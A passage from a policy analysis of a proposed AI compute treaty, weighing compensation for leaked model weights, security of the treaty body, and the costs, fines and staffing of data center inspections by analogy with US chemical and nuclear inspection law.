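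A hyperscaler that filed a declaration under a promise of confidentiality would be in the same position as Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. Stating in a compute law that the treaty body and other governments would see the data might not spare the government from paying compensation, because Monsanto had received something in return for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a rule that made raisin growers give up part of their crop, the Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special government benefit. A court could decide that running a data center isn't one either. The government would have a stronger argument if Congress made reporting a condition of a licence that gave companies a real benefit.

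*Monsanto* alone would probably not cover a leak by a foreign inspector, because the Constitution requires payment for what the US government takes, and an inspector who sells a secret is not acting for the government. The CWC Implementation Act addresses this by treating the inspector's action as the government's own. The Additional Protocol Implementation Act has no such provision, so a nuclear company would have to persuade a court that the United States was responsible for a leak by an IAEA employee.

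A right to compensation would also make it hard for an operator that feared a leak to block an inspection under the Fifth Amendment. The Supreme Court said in *Monsanto* that a court cannot stop a taking for public use in advance if the owner can sue for payment afterwards. The operator could still object to the search under the Fourth Amendment.

### Whether money could replace a model

A court would normally award the market value of the lost secret. If an AI developer trained a model for 90 days on the 50,000 chips in one hall of the example campus, it would use 108 million chip-hours, which would cost $216 million at an assumed price of $2 each. That is more than twice the OPCW's annual budget, and it excludes staff, data, failed experiments and the profits the developer hoped to make. The government could pay from a permanent federal fund for court judgments, but a few such cases would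 make the agreement very expensive.

The burden of proof would also be harder to manage. If a Chinese company released a similar model six months after an inspection, the American developer could point to the timing. But the Chinese company might have hacked the developer, hired its engineers, trained on its model's public answers or had the same idea. If the court accepted the developer's basic case, US officials would have to rule out the inspectors as the source. Taxpayers could end up compensating AI companies for every theft that followed an inspection. The law could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to show that the inspectors had access to the specific files, and by requiring a full record of what they saw.

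Compensation could cover the developer's financial losses, especially since a newer model would soon replace the leaked one, but the copy would still exist. Anyone with the copy and enough chips could run the model and remove its safety features. If the agreement limited training, a government could use the leak to obtain a model it had promised not to train, without using its own chips for any prohibited training.

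The threat of sanctions would deter China less than it would most countries, because the United States already refuses to sell China weapons and restricts its access to advanced chips. The ban on landings by state-owned airlines would still hurt, but a president might waive it to save the agreement.

Chip designs would be less useful to a thief, because very few factories can make advanced chips from them. Inspectors in a data center would see finished chips, not design files. The main risk is that someone removes a chip to study it, which the law could prevent by forbidding inspectors to take hardware away. A chip's designer is usually a different company from the data center's operator, so the law should give the designer a right to compensation too.

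The safer rule for model weights is to forbid inspectors to collect them. The chemical act's ban on inspecting research data would not be enough, because it has an exception for anything the treaty requires. A compute law could say that no model weights, training code or training data may leave the site, even if the treaty body asks for them. Like the chemical rule on samples, this would conflict with the MIRI draft. It would also make it harder for inspectors to re-examine a run months later. To allow for that, the developer could keep a copy of the material in a sealed store on the campus, as chemical companies can keep plans locked up at the plant.

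One possible division would be:

| Information | Where it would stay | What the treaty body would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and training data | A sealed store on the campus | A pass or fail from checks run there |
| Usage logs and meter readings | With the operator | Hashes of the records, and monthly totals |
| Photographs and network layouts | Locked up on the campus | Nothing, unless inspectors found a discrepancy |
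| Number and type of chips at each site | With the operator and BIS | The full figures |

### The security a treaty body would need

A treaty body that held no model weights would still be an attractive target for espionage, because a military planner could use its register of each country's AI chip locations as a list of targets. Chemical rules are meant to hide which facility a record describes, but removing the name would do little to disguise a 300-megawatt campus with 200,000 chips, because a foreign analyst could recognise it from its size.

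The body's inspection plans would need as much protection as the register, because an operator that knew which sites the lottery had chosen could prepare before the official notice arrived. Someone who could change the records might be able to hide a whole cluster, so the body would have to guard against tampering as well as theft. For example, it could give each member government a hash of the register after every update. If an entry later changed without explanation, the register would no longer match the governments' hashes.

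The Douma case suggests simpler rules. Staff should not be able to copy files to their own devices, and no one person should be able to export the whole register. Inspectors could work on computers that the host country supplies and keeps, if they can check them for tampering. The body should pay for all this from its regular budget, not voluntary grants, and members would need to pay their contributions on time.

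The treaty body could also hold less information. The chemical annex lets a government's own National Authority store some confidential documents. A compute agreement could go further by leaving detailed declarations with the US and Chinese governments and giving the treaty body only hashes and the basic figures. A hacker in the treaty body's systems would then find much less worth stealing. Inspectors with a question would ask to see the original and check it against the hash. However, a government could refuse to produce a record when it mattered, though the other side would at least see the refusal.

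The choice of host country would matter too, because Dutch intelligence, not the OPCW, caught the Russian team in 2018. A compute body would need a host with an equally capable intelligence service that both the United States and China trusted not to spy on the body itself.

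## Costs, penalties and the inspection record

The largest cost the United States could face under the chemical treaty is compensation for a leaked secret, which it has apparently never had to pay. The regime's ordinary costs and fines are small. Chemical companies have had little reason to break the rules and risk the fines, but a hyperscaler might have one.

### What one inspection costs

In its latest estimates, published in the *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, Commerce counted 21 inspections in a year and 577 hours of company time for each, or 12,117 hours in all. An inspection cost the company $11,928 on average, including preparation and the final report. It cost the government $24,731, which covers the host team's salaries, travel and equipment and the FBI's expenses. A Schedule 2 inspection may last four or five days,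 and one for unscheduled chemicals typically takes two.

Some of these numbers are less reliable than others. The 577 hours come from mock inspections at two plants, held before the rules took effect in 1999. The dollar figures come from the companies themselves, which must report their costs to BIS within 90 days of an inspection. Commerce values company time at a federal pay rate of $56.52 an hour. At that rate, 577 hours would be worth about $32,600, nearly three times what companies reported spending, so the true number of hours is probably closer to 200.

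The count of 21 also seems to be old. In 2019 the Department of Commerce gave the same number for fiscal year 2018, with almost identical counts of declarations. It has since updated the costs, which were then $7,017 for the company and $18,343 for the government, but apparently not the counts. There were 14 inspections in 2015, so the current number could easily be higher or lower than 21.

### The forecasts of the 1990s

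Opponents of the treaty had expected far higher costs. Spring warned of direct costs of up to $200 million a year, billions more in indirect costs, and more than 7,700 facilities that might have to report or accept inspections. The 2025 filing values all the time companies spend on declarations and inspections at $893,863 a year, less than a two-hundredth of Spring's upper figure for direct costs, even before adjusting for inflation.

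Spring's $200 million forecast works out at about $26,000 per facility, close to the $24,000 that companies reported spending on an average inspection in the early years, according to the five-year review by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) (2006). The forecast would have been roughly right if every facility had been inspected every year, but only about 640 sites had to declare, and inspectors visited about a dozen a year. BIS also overestimated the cost of an inspection. The $24,000 was 55 percent below its 1999 forecast, which must have been about $53,000.

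The indirect costs are harder to check. Companies lose some production or management time, and Commerce accepts that small firms may be affected most. Each year BIS asks the public whether the treaty has harmed legitimate business, to help it prepare a certification to Congress. One such notice covered commercial work with Schedule 1 chemicals (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). When Commerce invited comments on the declaration forms in March 2025, it received none, though companies losing billions of dollars would presumably have responded.

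### How many inspections, and how many refusals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hosted 67 industry inspections from May 2000 to February 2006 and reached 100 in 2008, according to its *BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections*. There seems to be no published total since then. At 12 to 21 inspections a year, the total would now be between 300 and 480, probably toward the lower end because the pandemic interrupted inspections. Congress should know the exact number, because the U.S. Code requires a partly classified annual report on inspections, their costs and any inspectors the United States has barred.

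No public record shows that a company has ever refused consent to a chemical inspection, or that the government has ever sought a warrant for one. A warrant case might never become public, but BIS's five-year review describes its early problems in some detail and mentions no refusals. The warrant procedure that lawyers argued over in the 1990s has therefore probably never been used, and no court has ruled on whether it works. If a hyperscaler refused an inspection, its case could be the first to test such a statute in court.

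For the first 18 months of inspections, US officials and OPCW teams disagreed about how much access the treaty required. They settled this with longer orientation tours and clearer guidance on where a plant site ends. The first inspections under a compute law would probably produce similar arguments about data halls and cables, so visits in the first year should be longer and less frequent than later ones.

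Even less information is available about the nuclear regime. No agency appears to have published a count of IAEA complementary access visits to private US locations, or of refusals. If BIS was right in 2008 to expect at most a few visits a year, there have been no more than a few dozen since the protocol took effect in 2009. OMB.report's *Additional Protocol Report Forms* shows that the White House budget office, which reviews federal forms, renewed the protocol's reporting forms without change in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023.

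### What the visits found

BIS reported in 2006 that it had been able to demonstrate compliance at every plant inspected. Inspectors did find mistakes in declarations, usually because head office staff had used sales figures when the treaty asks for what the plant produced, processed or consumed. The companies then had to amend their declarations. Data center operators could easily make the same mistake by declaring the chips they had ordered instead of those they had installed.

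By that time inspectors had taken samples at industrial plants only twice worldwide, both times outside the United States and at the host government's request. Commerce's later figures include one US inspection with sampling, at a Schedule 2 plant. Most of the record therefore comes from tours, interviews and paperwork.

A clean record from so few visits does not rule out some cheating. Suppose inspectors had chosen all 67 sites at random and would have noticed any violation. If 4.4 percent of declared sites had been violating the treaty, the chance of visiting none of them would have been 0.956^67, or about 5 percent. The record up to 2006 was therefore strong evidence against widespread cheating, but was consistent with violations at up to about 28 of the 640 sites. The real uncertainty is larger, because the OPCW did not choose Schedule 2 plants at random and inspectors might miss a well-hidden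 violation.

Finding a single violator is much harder. With 21 visits a year spread evenly over about 620 inspectable sites, a given plant has a 3.4 percent chance of a visit each year and a 29 percent chance over ten years. Visits to declared sites also provide almost no evidence about undeclared ones.

A compute law with a high threshold could avoid much of this problem, since inspectors could visit every covered site each year and would only have to sample the chips inside.

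### Fines and prison terms

Both implementing acts punish impeding an authorised visit and willfully failing to keep records, file reports or give officials access to records. The chemical act sets a much lower fine for these recordkeeping, reporting and access failures than for impeding a visit. The fines for chemical and nuclear sites are in separate chapters of the U.S. Code, and the current maximums are in the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*.

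| Violation | Maximum in the statute | Current maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Impeding a chemical inspection | $25,000 a day | $48,119 a day |
| Failing to report or keep records, chemical act | $5,000 | $9,624 |
| Impeding complementary access | $25,000 a day | $39,106 a day |
| Failing to report or keep records, nuclear act | $25,000 | $39,106 |

Agencies normally raise these amounts every January. The White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* (2026), so the 2025 amounts still apply. Under the chemical act, anyone who knowingly commits either kind of violation can also go to prison for up to a year.

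For chemical violations, the Bureau of Industry and Security investigates, prepares the charges and negotiates settlements, while the State Department opens the case and issues the penalty order. The company has 15 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works within an agency. The judge must consider the company's ability to pay, its past violations and whether it has a compliance programme. The company can then appeal to a federal court. The government can deduct the fine from money it owes the company, which would make it easy to collect from a cloud provider with federal contracts.

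Officials have hardly used these powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists one case on its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations Violations* page, an order against GEOMET Technologies dated March 24, 2011. With only one published case in more than 25 years, BIS probably deals with most errors by asking companies to correct them. That approach suits an industry that supported the treaty, but it also means that nobody knows how well the penalties would work against a company determined to resist.

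### What the same fines would mean to a hyperscaler

A company that blocked a chemical inspection every day for a year would owe at most $9.1 million at the rate in the statute, or $17.6 million at the current rate. Amazon's computing plan for US government customers alone is worth up to $50 billion, and $9.1 million is less than 0.02 percent of that.

At the example campus, one hall of 50,000 chips would earn $100,000 an hour if the operator charged $2 per chip-hour, so the daily fine of $48,119 is less than half an hour's revenue. In a day at full speed, the hall could also perform about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, enough for four training runs at the limit in the MIRI draft. An operator with something to hide could treat the fine as a minor expense.

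Failing to declare chips would cost even less. If the former factory in Ohio held 13,000 undeclared H100s, worth about $325 million at an assumed $25,000 each, the chemical act's maximum fine for a missing report would be $9,624. Even maximum fines for every quarterly report missed over five years would total less than $200,000.

The strongest tool in the chemical act is a court order, which federal district courts can issue to stop a violation or compel a company to do what the act requires. A company that disobeyed would be in contempt, and the judge could set a daily fine large enough to make it comply. Because court proceedings take time, a compute law should let the government ask for an order as soon as an operator defies a warrant.

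### Penalties large enough to matter

Export control law already provides a model. Its maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so larger deals can carry larger fines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* describes a $252 million penalty, the statutory maximum, that the agency announced in February 2026 against Applied Materials for exporting chipmaking equipment to a restricted buyer. Cadence Design Systems had agreed to pay $95 million the year before, most of the $108 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in fiscal 2025.

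A compute law could set the maximum penalty at twice the value of the chips that an operator hid or kept from inspectors. The maximum would then be $650 million for the hidden site in Ohio and $2.5 billion for blocking access to a hall of 50,000 chips. Penalties for honest mistakes should stay low, because the chemical regime depends on companies coming forward to amend their forms.

Fines of that size would make the procedure for imposing them more important. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud through its own in-house judges, because the defendant had a right to a jury. A hyperscaler facing a nine-figure penalty would raise the same objection to a hearing before an administrative law judge. Suing in a district court would be slower but safer for the government.

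Executives may worry more about prison than about a fine that shareholders pay. Export control crimes carry up to 20 years in prison, compared with a maximum of one year for obstruction under the chemical act. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China illegally. A compute law could require a named executive to sign each declaration, so that prosecutors would know whom to hold responsible for a deliberate lie.

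The government could also cut off a company's supply of chips. The executive order for the chemical act lets the Commerce Department suspend or revoke the export privileges of people who break the weapons ban. A ban on buying new chips would hurt a data center operator more than losing export privileges, since the operator replaces its hardware every few years. It would also hurt the operator's customers, so it would be best as a last resort against an operator that still refused to admit inspectors after a court order.

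### What inspecting data centers might cost

There is no budget for compute inspections to copy, so any estimate depends on its assumptions. The one below takes 100 sites, the top of the likely range for a threshold like the one BIS proposed in 2024. Inspectors visit each site once a year and return to 20 of them chosen by lottery, for 120 visits in all. The other assumptions are:

- The company spends 577 hours on preparation, records and briefings, which is probably too many.
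- Two technicians, an inspector and a US escort take 15 minutes to read each serial number.
- Everyone's time costs $150 an hour.
- The host team and the international inspectors each spend another $50,000 per visit on planning, travel and reports, about twice the government's total cost for a chemical inspection.
- Each server that inspectors open holds eight chips and is out of service for two hours, at $2 per chip-hour.

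The two columns use the sample sizes worked out earlier for the example campus, which are 300 serial numbers to detect a 1 percent discrepancy and 4,700 to detect a discrepancy of about 130 chips.

| Cost | 300 serial numbers | 4,700 serial numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | $109,000 | $439,000 |
| Servers out of service | $10,000 | $150,000 |
| US host team | $61,000 | $226,000 |
| International inspectors | $61,000 | $226,000 |
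| One visit | $241,000 | $1.04 million |
| 120 visits | $29 million | $125 million |

Power meters in 400 halls, at $50,000 each a year, and 30 staff to run the register, at $200,000 each, would add $26 million, bringing the total to between about $55 million and $150 million a year. With only ten sites, the total would fall to roughly $11 million to $20 million. The higher figures are probably overestimates, since smaller sites would need fewer checks under a strict limit and seals would shorten repeat visits. But pulling a server out of a large training run could interrupt the whole run, which would cost far more than two hours of that server's time.

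Either total is far more than the chemical regime costs, but small compared with the industry the programme would cover. At the same $2 rate, the example campus would earn about $3.5 billion a year. The operator's share of the more thorough visit, $589,000, would be less than 0.02 percent of that revenue. The US government's share of the whole programme, including the meters and the register, would be about $33 million to $53 million. BIS asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

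A permanent presence like the one in the MIRI draft would cost more. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so one foreign inspector and one American escort at each site would require ten. At $250,000 per employee, staffing 100 sites would cost $250 million a year, not including the cost of counting chips.

Finding the staff might be harder than finding the money. Commerce now assigns three full-time employees to processing chemical declarations, down from six in 2019. The thorough visit would need 13 escorts at a time, or 39 over three shifts. If each escort could work on 20 visits a year, the programme would need about 234. A programme of lighter visits, with five teams working two shifts, would need about 60. The escorts would have to understand server hardware well enough to judge an inspector's request, and BIS's entire 2027 budget request included only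 38 specialised engineers.
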